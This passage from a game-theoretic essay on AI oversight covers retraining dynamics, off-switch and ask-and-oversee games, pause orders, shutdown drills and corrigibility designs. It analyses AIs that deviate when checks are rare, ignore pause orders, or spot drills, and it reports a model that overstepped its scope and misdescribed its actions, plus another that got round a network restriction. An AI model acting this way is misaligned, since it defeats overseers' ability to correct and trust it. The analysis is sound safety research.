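| 4 | 100% | Succeeds | 67% | Succeeds |
| 5 | 0% | Fails | 50% | Fails |
| 6 | 100% | Succeeds | 60% | Succeeds |

With all the data, the forecasts approach 50%, but the failures still occur every other round, much as the players in fictitious play kept cycling while their estimates converged.

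Farina and Perdomo prove that a mixture of models can be stable even where no single model is. Their theorem applies to any "no-regret" training method, meaning one whose average error eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random among all the models trained so far, no single model would do noticeably better on the data this mixture produces. The result requires no assumption about how people respond, and a version covers several developers whose models affect the same users.

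However, it gives limited support to predictions about real AI systems. Developers normally deploy their latest model, not one picked at random from all their past models. The no-regret guarantees that Farina and Perdomo use for familiar training methods also assume that the measure of error is convex, which is generally not true for large neural networks.

A stable model may not be a good one either. *Performative Prediction* distinguishes stable models from optimal ones, which have the lowest error after people respond to the predictions, and finds that the two generally differ. Neither has to be the safest. In the example, a constant forecast of 60% would be wrong every time, but it would lead people to check every task, so none would fail.

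### What repeated retraining settles on

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model strongly influences its own data. In his basic case, the outcome is a weighted sum of the model's prediction and a "stable signal", the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. For example, how long people watch a video may depend on its quality and on how prominently a platform displays it, which in turn depends on the platform's prediction. Retraining then gives

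next prediction = *α* × stable signal + *β* × current prediction.

This has the same form as the equation for the cobweb market, with *β* as the slope, and it converges if *β* lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose people's approval of an AI's action depends on the action's merit with a weight of 0.1 and on the AI's own recommendation with a weight of 0.9. If an action with a merit of 1 starts with a score of 0, successive models score it 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and the score eventually approaches 1. So even a small weight on merit can be enough to correct the score, but the score takes 22 rounds to pass 0.9, or five and a half years at one new model every three months.

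If *β* is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that developers can prevent this by penalising large predictions or by rescaling them after each round. For example, with *β* at 1.5 and a suitable penalty, actions with merits of 1 and 0.5 end up with scores of 0.2 and 0.1. Retraining preserves the ranking of the actions but not the size of their scores.

The thresholds in the oversight games depend on actual probabilities, so rankings are not enough. If the same process shrank a 50% chance of oversight to an estimate of 10%, an AI in the ask-and-oversee game would stop asking. Hardt gives a way to recover the original scale from two successive rounds of retraining, but it works only if people's response stays constant.

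Even the ranking can change if people rely on the AI more for some actions than for others. Suppose the stable part of people's approval is 0.5 for a simple action and 0.4 for a technical one. People find the technical action harder to judge, so they give the AI's recommendation a weight of 0.6 for that action and 0.2 for the simple one. Without a penalty, the scores settle at 0.5 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.625 for the simple action and 0.4 / (1 − 0.6) = 1 for the technical one, so the worse action ranks higher.

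The stable signal may also have little to do with merit. If overseers tend to approve confident explanations whichever model produces them, that preference is a stable signal too, and retraining will make a model sound more confident.

Hardt applies the same analysis to language models that train partly on the output of earlier models. If 90% of each new training set comes from the previous model and 10% is fresh data from a fixed source, the gap between the model and that source shrinks by 10% per round. Keeping all the old data slows this down. Even if half of each addition is fresh, in the long run the total number of rounds must grow about a hundredfold to shrink the gap to a tenth of its size.

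### When people's preferences change too

In Hardt's basic case, people respond to a given model the same way no matter how long they have used AI. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let people's preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. Simulated users choose among the model's outputs in each round, and the next model trains on their choices.

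If the training data contain nothing else, the system has many equilibria. In each, the model produces only one kind of output and the users prefer it. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that generates images of ten kinds of thing. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. But when a fixed, evenly mixed collection of images made up 90% of the training data, all ten kinds stayed close to equal shares in both cases.

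Wei and colleagues also prove that enough fixed data leads to a single equilibrium from any starting point, but their bound is very conservative. It guarantees a single equilibrium only if the users' choices supply less than one ten-billionth of the training data, assuming users are as selective as they were in the experiment. In the experiment itself, both starting points gave similar results when users' choices supplied 10% of the data.

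These simulations concern the content that models generate, but expectations also reinforce each other in the ask-and-oversee game. Suppose a line of models starts at play and trust. Trusting users dislike requests, so retraining on their data halves the rate of asking in each generation. The developer adds a fixed share of demonstrations in which the AI always asks. If demonstrations make up 5% of the data, the rate of asking never rises above 9.5%, and users have no reason to start overseeing. If they make up 15%, the second model asks 21% of the time, just above the 20% threshold, so users who judge by the current model will begin to oversee. Requests then become worth making, and users' feedback can favour asking.

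### Trained systems that reason about their overseers

Adaptation can also produce a system that works out what its partner will do. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent's internal activity contained information about its partner's skill and next move, partly because the agent had learned to predict what would happen next. This information allowed it to adjust to new partners without further training. Language models also adjust to their opponents. For example, the models in Kim's study guessed lower against AI systems than against humans.

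Such a system can behave the same in training as one with simpler habits. In the inspection game, where the grader detects 60% of deviations, one AI might learn always to comply, while another might learn to estimate the chance of detection and comply only if it is above 20%. Both comply throughout training and earn the same score. But with an overseer who checks 5% of the time, the calculating AI expects to gain 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75 from each deviation, so it deviates, while the habitual AI still complies. Models can sometimes tell tests from deployment, so a developer may not be able to tell from good test results which kind of AI it has.

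The learning-based justification supports predictions about the habitual AI in situations that resemble its training. It can also explain how the calculating AI acquired its goals and its way of estimating risks, but that AI's choice in a new situation depends on what it concludes at the time. The eductive justification isn't enough on its own for this case either, because it assumes that the players' payoffs and rationality are known. Here, training produces the AI's payoffs and rationality, and the overseer cannot observe either directly. Predicting the AI's behaviour requires knowing what training led it to pursue, what it believes about this overseer, and how well it reasons from those goals and beliefs. Binmore's proposal to model players as machines suits this case, provided someone can find out how the machine reaches its choices.

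Reasoning can make an AI more or less likely to defer than habit would. Suppose an AI in the off-switch game learned to defer by training on acts that were good 60% of the time, with a human who erred 10% of the time. It later considers an act that it is 95% sure is good. At that confidence, it gains by deferring only if the human errs less than 5% of the time, so it will stop deferring to this human if it calculates the payoffs but continue if it acts from habit. Conversely, an AI that learned to act alone on routine tasks may recognise that it is much less reliable on an unfamiliar one. Reasoning will then lead it to defer, even though its habit is to act alone.

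A developer could look for this kind of reasoning by changing only what the AI is told about its overseer. If the AI asks for permission when told that someone reviews every action, but not when told that reviews are rare, its deference depends on its expectations about oversight.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and communicating its actions. In terms of the ask-and-oversee game, the model sometimes played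 when its developer wanted it to ask.

So training does not ensure the intended play, even when an experienced developer is trying to produce it. The reports do not give the cause of the model's overstepping or how often it happened. According to Digital Trends, the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it is hard to balance this kind of persistence against staying in scope. One possible explanation is that a grader that rewards finished tasks also penalises stopping to ask. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause.

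OpenAI used its power to correct the model when it withheld it from the public. It could do this whether or not the model was willing to ask, because the developer controls the release. Withholding the model also kept users from adapting to one that asked too rarely. Correcting a system that is already running can take longer. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got round a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

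The reports also don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra had a habit of pressing on or had concluded that its users would not object. OpenAI could reduce a habit by changing what the graders reward, but if the model was relying on a belief about its users, OpenAI would also have to change that belief, which would be difficult if most users do approve whatever the model does.

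## Shutdown decisions that are never reached

Mistaken beliefs about things that never happen are harder to correct. Suppose an AI follows everyday instructions and its overseer never orders it to shut down. Whether the two are in a corrigible equilibrium depends on what the AI would do if ordered to shut down, and on what the overseer would do if the AI refused. The order and the refusal may never happen, especially with a very capable system, because a failed shutdown could be disastrous.

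A shutdown decision that is never reached is a problem for both justifications. Players who learn get no evidence about situations they never meet. Players who reason have to work out what would follow from a move they have concluded nobody will make. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen report the economist Ariel Rubinstein's suggestion that the unused part of a player's strategy is better understood as the other player's belief about what that player would do. On this view, "the AI would shut down if ordered to" describes what the overseer expects, and the overseer may be wrong.

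### Beliefs that experience never tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a state in which each player plays a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. Their beliefs about situations that never arise may be false, and may stay false however often they play, because the players never see anything that contradicts them.

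In the off-switch game, an AI might believe that the human errs 50% of the time when the true rate is 10%. By the formula 6 − 10*e*, it values deferring at 1 instead of 5, so it acts at once. Its actions turn out well 60% of the time and average 2, exactly as it expected. It never asks the human, so it never sees how well they would have answered and can't discover that acting yields 3 less on average than deferring would.

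This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the AI would gain by deferring to the human it actually faces. But an observer could not distinguish it from an equilibrium. If the human really would err half the time, acting would be the AI's best response, and both would behave as they do here.

An AI that trusts its overseer too much will learn this from experience, although one that trusts its overseer too little may not. If the AI believes the overseer errs 10% of the time and the true rate is 50%, it defers, receives an average payoff of 1 instead of the 5 it expected, and revises its estimate of the error rate.

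Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs of this kind "superstitions". They find that such beliefs also underlie the economist Robert Lucas's critique, which warns that past data can mislead a government about the effects of a new policy. An overseer can be misled in a similar way. After always checking an AI and finding that it complied, the overseer may conclude that checks are unnecessary and stop making them. The AI's deviations can then expose the mistake. In the off-switch game, however, the false belief keeps the AI from taking the one action that would expose it.

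Reasoning can remove some superstitions. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) refines the concept by letting players use what they know about each other's payoffs. An AI that knows the human shares its payoff could then rule out that the human would stop every act, but it could not rule out a 50% error rate in the human's judgment, because payoffs describe only what the human wants.

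### How much experimentation would help

The AI could correct its belief by deferring a few times to see what happens. Suppose, as in fictitious play, that its 50% estimate has the weight of ten imaginary requests, five of which the human got wrong. The AI will prefer to defer once the estimate falls below 40%. Three correct answers are enough, since 5/13 is about 38%. If one answer is wrong, the AI needs six real requests in total. If the estimate has the weight of 1,000 imaginary requests, the AI needs about 334 real ones at the human's true error rate.

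These figures assume the AI finds out whether each answer was right. When the human stops an act, perhaps nobody will ever learn whether it would have turned out well. The acts the human permits still provide evidence about the error rate, because about 7% of them turn out badly if the rate is 10%, compared with 40% if it is 50%.

The AI expects to lose 1 by its first experiment, so it will never try one if it cares only about its current act. A patient AI might, because discovering that the human's error rate is below 40% would improve all its later choices. If its prior belief has the weight of ten requests and follows the usual beta distribution, it assigns a 27% chance to the error rate being that low. With a weight of 1,000, it puts the chance at practically zero, so it has no reason to experiment however patient it is. A developer could make it defer at random on 1% of its acts, but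 it would then need more than 33,000 acts to change its mind.

Experiments cannot supply this evidence when a single bad result is irreversible. To be 95% confident that a powerful AI resists real shutdown orders less than 1% of the time, overseers need about 300 orders without a failure. But if it does resist 1% of the time, 300 orders have a 95% chance of producing at least one irreversible failure. Stopping earlier is safer but less informative, since 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The overseers could test a weaker system or run a simulation, where they can undo a failure, but they would still have to assume that the powerful system behaves the same way when the stakes are real.

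### Backward induction

Reasoning might fill the gap, because a player can think about a shutdown order without ever having seen one. The usual method is backward induction, which finds the best choice at each of the last decisions in a game, takes those choices as given, and works back to the start in the same way. The AI in the off-switch game used this method to conclude that it should defer to a human who would permit only good acts when asked. Backward induction also rules out what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "empty threat", a plan that a player would never want to carry out, such as the human's plan to stop everything.

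Robert Aumann gave this method an eductive foundation in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where everyone sees all earlier moves, they will follow the backward-induction path. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that the theorem covers a natural class of such games, in which the method gives a single outcome.

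The theorem needs what *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) calls "substantive" rationality, which means that a player would choose rationally at every decision, including those they know they will never face. Common knowledge of "material" rationality, which covers only the decisions players do face, is not enough in general. In the off-switch equilibrium where the AI acts because the human would stop everything, the human never has to decide, so material rationality does not rule that equilibrium out.

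Material rationality is enough in the centipede game, the standard example in this debate. In a short version, Ann moves first and can stop for 2, leaving Bob 1. If she continues, Bob can stop for 4, leaving her 1. If he continues, Ann can stop for 4, leaving him 3. If she continues again, Bob can stop for 6, leaving her 3. If nobody stops, Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5. Bob does better by stopping at the last move, and at each earlier move a player does better by stopping if the other would stop next. Under backward induction Ann therefore stops immediately, although both would get more if neither ever stopped.

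Aumann reaches the same result without considering what would happen after an unexpected move. Suppose that, under common knowledge of rationality, play can reach a certain turn but never go past it. If that turn isn't Ann's first, the player who moves just before it knows the game will end there and would earn more by stopping first, so play never reaches it. The turn must therefore be Ann's first.

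### What to believe after an unexpected move

Binmore rejects Aumann's reading of Aumann's own 1995 theorem. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he points out that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if they left it. But leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which the other players would be foolish to ignore when they decide how to respond. In the centipede game, if Ann continues when she should stop according to the theory, Bob may reasonably wonder whether she will continue again. If he thinks she will, he should continue too, and if Ann foresees that, continuing was a good idea.

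Aumann insists that his theorem covers only the path of play, not what players would do off it. Binmore replies that nobody can then judge whether staying on the path is rational. Aumann considers the argument from "if she did stay in" unsound, and offers his proof for the centipede game as a way to avoid it.

In *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1992) imagines a book, *Theory of Games*, that states what it is rational for any player to do in any situation, and asks whether the book could ever contain anything except backward induction. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), he shows that the players cannot all keep believing in each other's rationality in every possible course of play, because some moves would destroy that belief.

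The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argues in *Belief revision in games* (1998) that the rationality of a choice depends on how players would revise their beliefs after a surprise, as well as on what they believe now. Deliberation always involves situations that the player knows will not occur, as he notes in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996). He proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction. His result and Aumann's are both correct, because the two men interpret "if the player were to face this decision" differently. Aumann holds the players' beliefs about each other fixed when he imagines the unexpected decision, whereas Stalnaker lets them change.

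Whether Aumann's claim holds therefore depends largely on what "knowledge" means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aumann's defenders can say that players never lose common knowledge, whatever they imagine, while the objections concern common belief, which evidence can overturn. Binmore himself later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), that Aumann's claim holds if one reinterprets knowledge suitably. But no overseer has knowledge of an AI system that evidence could not overturn.

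Balkenborg and Winter's *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* identifies a weaker requirement within Aumann's framework. Each player must know that the others will be rational at later decisions, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. The off-switch game meets this requirement easily, because the human moves last. Even a human surprised by a request has the same reason to permit only good acts. The dispute starts to matter when the overseer's best response depends on what the AI will do next.

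### An ignored pause order

Suppose the overseer orders an AI to pause, and everyone is certain that the AI shares the overseer's aims and understands the overseer's orders. If the AI obeys, both get a payoff of 0. If it ignores the order, the overseer can repeat it, explain it and then repeat it, or shut the system down for good. The best response depends on why the AI ignored the order. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the overseer.

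| Why the AI ignored the order | Repeat | Explain and repeat | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| **Misunderstanding** | −6 | −2 | −10 |
| **Different goal** | −50 | −50 | −10 |

If the AI didn't pause because the order was lost in transmission, it will obey once the order arrives, so the overseer should repeat it. If the AI thought the order applied to another task, it will make the same mistake when the order is repeated, so the overseer should explain which task the order covers. If the AI has a goal that pausing would frustrate, it will ignore any further order, and the overseer should shut it down while they can.

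Backward induction from the original assumptions leads the overseer to repeat the order. An AI that shares the overseer's aims will obey the second time, so the overseer loses only 1. But an AI like that would have obeyed the first time. Bayes' rule, the usual formula for updating beliefs, doesn't help either, because it would require dividing by the probability the overseer had given to the AI disobeying, which was zero.

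Theorists have proposed several policies for interpreting unexpected moves. Reinhard Selten treated them as accidents, or "trembles", which have no bearing on what a player will do later. In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea, 2004), players continue to believe that the opponent is acting optimally, but revise their view of the opponent's preferences as little as possible. Here, the overseers might conclude that the AI cares slightly more than they expected about finishing its current step, in which case it will probably obey the next order.

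Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) analyse forward induction, in which a player treats a surprising move as deliberate and asks what the other player hoped to gain. They base it on "strong belief", a belief that the player keeps until events contradict it. An overseer who strongly believed that the AI was rational would look for a goal that made ignoring the order worthwhile, and might reach a much more alarming explanation than Perea's.

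Perea's policy and Battigalli and Siniscalchi's can both lead to the backward-induction outcome, so they give the same prediction as long as nothing surprising happens. They can differ on what to conclude after the AI has ignored an order, which is when the overseer needs an answer.

An overseer who allows for error from the start can use Bayes' rule. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has a different goal and would ignore any pause order. Otherwise, it ignores 1% of orders by accident and 3% through misunderstanding. When it ignores an order, the probability that it has a different goal rises to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04), or about 20%. Shutting the AI down is better than explaining when this probability is above one in six, so the overseer should shut it down. If accidents and misunderstandings were twice as common, the probability would be about 11% and the overseer should explain,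 so the best response to a less reliable AI is more lenient.

Whether the AI obeys an order depends on how it expects the overseer to interpret disobedience. Suppose an AI with a different goal gains 2 if it ignores the order and the overseer leaves it running, and loses 8 if the overseer shuts it down. It will ignore the order if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 20%. So it ignores the order if it expects the overseer to treat disobedience as an accident or a misunderstanding, and obeys if it expects the overseer to be suspicious.

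An AI with the right goal can face the same question. Suppose it knows that pausing in the middle of a file transfer would corrupt the files, a shared loss of 3. Finishing the transfer first leads to a loss of only 1 or 2 if the overseer then repeats or explains the order, but a loss of 10 if the overseer shuts it down.

These expectations can cycle, as in the inspection game. If suspicion makes every AI with a different goal obey, orders are ignored only for innocent reasons, and the overseer should go back to explaining. The AI with a different goal then has a reason to ignore orders again. With the original error rates, the two sides are in equilibrium when such an AI ignores 79% of orders and the overseer shuts the system down after 20% of ignored orders.

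### Drills, trembles and rules

A shutdown drill is a real order to pause or shut down, given when little depends on the result. Drills mainly support the learning-based justification, because they regularly create a situation that would otherwise never occur. They can show how often an AI misses or misreads an order, and whether its overseers notice. A similar exercise, in which the AI must ask permission on randomly chosen tasks, would correct its false belief about the human in the off-switch game.

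Drills provide evidence about how an AI would respond to real orders only if it cannot tell the difference. An AI with a different goal could obey every order it recognised as a drill, so if it recognised them all, a perfect record would be no evidence about its goal. If it mistook even 1% of drills for real orders and ignored those, 300 drills would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

Trembles mainly help the eductive justification. If every move has some small probability, every decision can be reached and Bayes' rule always applies. Suppose the AI in the off-switch game intends to act but defers by mistake 1% of the time. The human's plan then matters, because when the AI defers, permitting only good acts earns 6 and stopping everything earns 0. This gives the human a reason to choose well, which gives the AI a reason to defer on purpose. However, trembles do not remove the play-and-trust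 equilibrium of the ask-and-oversee game, because a 1% chance of an accidental request is far below the 20% that would make overseeing worthwhile.

Trembles also weaken the premise they are meant to support. Dekel and Gul note in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that a cautious player, who never rules out any of the opponent's strategies, cannot also be certain that the opponent is rational. The assumption that trembles are independent also becomes hard to believe when they repeat. Suppose again that 1% of AI systems have a different goal and ignore every order, while the rest ignore 1% of orders by accident. After one ignored order, the two explanations are about equally likely. After two, the probability of a different goal is 99%. But a broken communication channel would lose both orders, so the overseer should check the channel before relying on this calculation. Developers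 who build real trembles into a system, as random exploration, also give learners evidence that the learners would otherwise lack.

Overseers can also decide in advance how they will interpret disobedience. For example, a rule could require an AI that cannot pause at once to report the reason within a minute. If the overseer can verify the reason, the overseer explains or waits. If the AI neither pauses nor reports, the overseer shuts it down. This helps the eductive justification, because the AI no longer has to guess how the overseer will interpret its disobedience. Publishing the rule can also help the players coordinate. The AI with the unfinished file transfer can then delay safely. An AI with a different goal could invent an excuse, so how well the rule works depends on how well the overseer can check the reasons.

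The AI also has to believe that the overseer will follow the rule. Suppose the AI neither pauses nor reports, and the overseer is 95% sure that it misunderstood. The overseer loses 4.4 on average by explaining and 10 by shutting the AI down, so it would rather make an exception, and the threat of shutdown is empty. A reputation for strictness may not solve this, as Selten's chain-store paradox illustrates. A shop with branches in 20 towns threatens a price war against any new rival. In the last town it has nobody left to deter, so it will not fight there. Fighting in the 19th town would therefore deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. An overseer who supervises 20 systems in turn could face the same problem.

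An automatic shutdown would make the rule credible, but at the original error rates it would cause an average loss of 0.4 for every order given to a well-intentioned AI that failed to report, compared with 0.08 for explaining. Drills can reduce this loss by finding faults that developers can fix. If developers cut innocent failures from 4% of orders to 0.1%, the average loss from automatic shutdown would fall to 0.01. Even without automation, an ignored order would then be much stronger evidence of a different goal. In the balanced state described above, an AI with a different goal would then ignore about 2% of orders instead of 79%.

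## Making deference follow from both justifications

Designers can often change the payoffs of an oversight game, and some changes make it unnecessary to choose between reasoning and learning as the justification for a prediction. In a dominance-solvable game, where repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves each player with only one, reasoners and learners end up playing the same strategies.

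### Where reasoning and learning meet

Milgrom and Roberts (1991) show in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games* that a wide class of learners end up using only strategies that survive this deletion. Their earlier paper, *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (1990), requires little of such learners. A player may choose any strategy unless another would have done better against everything the opponents have done recently. "Recently" can mean since any past date, as long as the player eventually stops relying on what happened before it. Fictitious play and Bayesian learning both meet this requirement, and the players don't need to know each other's payoffs.

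The argument goes through the same rounds as reasoning from common knowledge of rationality, but players rely on experience instead of reasoning. After some date nobody uses a strictly dominated strategy, so recent experience contains only the remaining strategies. Players then drop any strategy that is strictly dominated in this smaller game, and so on.

The 1991 paper's "sophisticated" learners can also anticipate how their opponents will adapt. This may help them reach the surviving strategies faster, but it does not lead them to one that the deletion has ruled out.

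The result does not cover a player who has stopped adapting, such as an AI whose fixed weights keep it using a dominated strategy. If players experiment at random, it applies only to rounds without experimentation. It also gives no prediction for the inspection game or the original ask-and-oversee game, where every strategy survives.

The ask-and-oversee game is nevertheless close to one where deference follows from both justifications. It has strategic complementarities, meaning that each player gains more from doing their part when the other is more likely to do theirs. Milgrom and Roberts prove that in such games the highest and lowest strategies that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies are equilibria. Here the highest are ask and oversee and the lowest are play and trust, so deletion excludes nothing. But the result also implies that a game of this type with only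 one pure equilibrium is dominance-solvable, so a designer only has to stop play and trust from being an equilibrium.

Removing the bad equilibrium would not always be enough. Guesnerie (2005), in *Strategic Substitutabilities versus Strategic Complementarities*, finds that uniqueness often leads to eductive stability when expectations reinforce each other, but not when they work against each other. For example, the cobweb market with a slope of −1.5 had a single equilibrium that reasoning could not reach.

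### Paying the AI to ask

Suppose the designer adds 0.15 to the AI's payoff whenever the AI asks, and leaves the human's payoffs unchanged. Each cell gives the AI's payoff and then the human's.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.6, −0.6 |
| **AI asks** | −0.45, −0.6 | −0.05, −0.2 |

Asking is now strictly dominant for the AI, which gains 0.05 by asking a human who trusts it and 0.55 by asking one who oversees. A human who knows this expects the AI to ask, and so does better to oversee. The AI doesn't need to reason about the human at all, and the human needs only one step of reasoning about the AI, which most of Kneeland's subjects could manage.

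Learners reach the same equilibrium, even from a starting point that previously led to play and trust. In the earlier example, the AI stopped asking long before the 125 or so requests needed to change the human's mind. With the payment, the AI keeps asking, and the human starts to oversee after losing an extra 0.1 on each request they ignore, or about 12.5 in total.

The reward for asking has to exceed the 0.1 that the AI loses by making a request. At exactly 0.1, an AI that expects trust would be indifferent between asking and playing, and play and trust would still be an equilibrium.

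Rewarding an AI for requests also encourages unnecessary ones. Even if the proposed action is harmless, the AI gains 0.05 by asking a trusting human, so it asks about everything. The human should then ignore the request, which lowers their payoff by 0.1, instead of reviewing it, which lowers it by 0.2.

The human can do this only if they know which actions are harmless before deciding whether to look. Otherwise they have to treat all requests alike, and overseeing is worthwhile only if more than 20% of the actions are harmful. If 10% are, the human's best response is to ignore every request. They then lose 0.15 per action on average, 0.1 for the request and 0.05 for the harm, compared with 0.05 if the AI never asked. The game is still dominance-solvable, but in its solution the AI always asks and the human never looks. Overman and Bayati developed their model partly because an AI might come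 to make more decisions than people can oversee, and this payment would add to the number.

Rewarding only requests about risky actions requires the designer to identify those actions in advance, and if that were easy, the AI would hardly need to ask. Rewarding only requests that the human reviews brings back the original problem, because an AI that expects the human to trust it still loses 0.1 by asking.

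The designer could instead pay the human 0.15 for overseeing. Overseeing becomes the dominant strategy, and the AI's best response is to ask about harmful actions and go ahead with harmless ones. The human gives up 0.1 in attention on every action, but the AI decides which actions need correction. This arrangement is better if the AI is better at recognising danger and the harm is large enough to justify constant attention.

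### The weak point in the off-switch game

The theorem covers only strict dominance. In the off-switch game, the human's best plan is only weakly dominant, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the human to adopt it.

Deleting weakly dominated strategies as well, in any order, would leave the AI deferring and the human permitting only good acts. In other games the order can matter, and Sobel's *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games* gives conditions under which it does not. Assuming that players will delete such strategies also requires its own justification, and Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler identify conditions for it.

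Learners cannot see a plan that nobody uses. According to *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), if players see each other's complete strategies after every round, fairly simple learning rules can settle only at an equilibrium, but otherwise they may settle elsewhere. In *Sophisticated reasoning, learning, and equilibrium in repeated games with imperfect feedback*, Battigalli and Bordoli (2024) make such learners strategically sophisticated too, but the result is still a refined form of self-confirming equilibrium.

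A designer can turn the weak dominance into strict dominance by sending 1% of the AI's acts to the human regardless of what the AI prefers. Like the trembles discussed earlier, this makes the human's plan matter every time, so reasoners can immediately work out that the AI should defer. Learners eventually reach the same result, but slowly if the AI has firm false beliefs about the human's judgment.

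### Deference that does not depend on beliefs

Some proposals build deference into the AI's objective, so that it defers regardless of what it expects the overseer to do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five objectives in order of priority: waiting for the human's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The AI maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, in which higher ones always outweigh lower ones. On the first objective, it scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.

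In the off-switch game, where the task is worth between −10 and +10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting then adds 86 to the total, while any loss on the task subtracts at most 20. The AI therefore waits even if it thinks the human is usually wrong. Nayebi points out that this also holds when the AI and the human have different information, where Garber and colleagues found that a rational AI might not ask. In their file-deletion example, always asking lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1 unless the AI can tell the human what it knows.

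An AI that defers in this way does so even when acting would be better. If the human errs 70% of the time in the off-switch game, for example, deferring is worth −1 and acting is worth 2. Nayebi proves that an AI can be corrigible without benefiting people, and adds an assumption of "vigilance" to ensure that it does benefit them. A vigilant human switches the AI off whenever their information suggests that its action would be worse than stopping. The proposal therefore ensures that the AI plays its part in the corrigible equilibrium, but assumes that the overseer does.

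In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) modifies an existing goal instead. In his example, an AI heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designer forbids the AI to refuse requests, the AI detours to press the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, the AI loops back over the tile to trigger a request. Similarly, an AI rewarded for each request for permission could split one job into five requests.

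Hudson's solution has four parts:

1. The AI can refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests.
2. The AI's score for an action is what the original goal would be expected to earn if the AI refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses them.
3. The AI gets a small bonus for choosing to accept updates.
4. The AI maximises the score of its current action only, so it has no stake in keeping its goal for later.

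Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the button subtracts 1, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| | Original goal | Modified goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight there, refuse updates** | 10 | 10 |
| **Go straight there, accept updates** | 5 | 10.1 |
| **Press the button first, refuse updates** | 9 | 9 |
| **Press the button first, accept updates** | 9 | 9.1 |

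The AI now goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. Accepting is worth 0.1 more than refusing, however likely the AI thinks a request is. The AI gets the bonus for being willing to accept, not for receiving a request, so it gains nothing by provoking one. Hudson warns that the modified goal does not discourage the AI from blocking updates in ways that have no downside for it, so developers must make sure that interference always has some downside.

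*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to an AI that maximises a utility function. As Hudson describes it, the layer includes a term that cancels the expected effect of a goal update. If the AI expects a utility of 10 from continuing and 0 after an update, the term would add 10 to the value of being updated. An exact cancellation leaves the AI indifferent between accepting the update and resisting it, and Hudson's bonus breaks this kind of tie. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes training an AI to have no goal except helping people correct its flaws, so no task reward would compete with deference.

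### Whether training can produce the intended objective

These designs make deference dominant in a game where the AI has the intended objective, but a developer still has to train that objective into the system. According to Hudson, an AI may need correction because developers can specify a goal wrongly, or because the AI can learn a correctly specified goal in a form that fails in new situations. Both reasons apply just as much to a corrigible goal. For example, an AI that accepted updates only when it thought someone was monitoring it could earn the full bonus throughout training if it always thought it was being monitored during training.

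Nayebi describes what remains as an ordinary machine-learning problem and calculates how much error the design can tolerate. In the one-step game, the probability of a safety failure is at most

*C* × (planning error + 4 × model error).

The constant *C* is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. For the weights above, it is at least 2.33, so errors of 0.01 each give a bound of about 12%. The model error is the largest difference between the learned and intended objectives over all possible histories. Good average performance in training does not show that this error is small, because the largest difference may occur in a situation that never came up in training.

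The guarantee for longer tasks applies only to an AI that values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the sum of the weights, where *γ* is the discount factor and the task's weight counts at its maximum value. The smallest margin is always less than a quarter of that sum, so *γ* must be below 1/9. Hudson's AI is even more short-sighted, but the score for each of its actions already includes the action's expected long-term results.

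### Committing to a rate of checks

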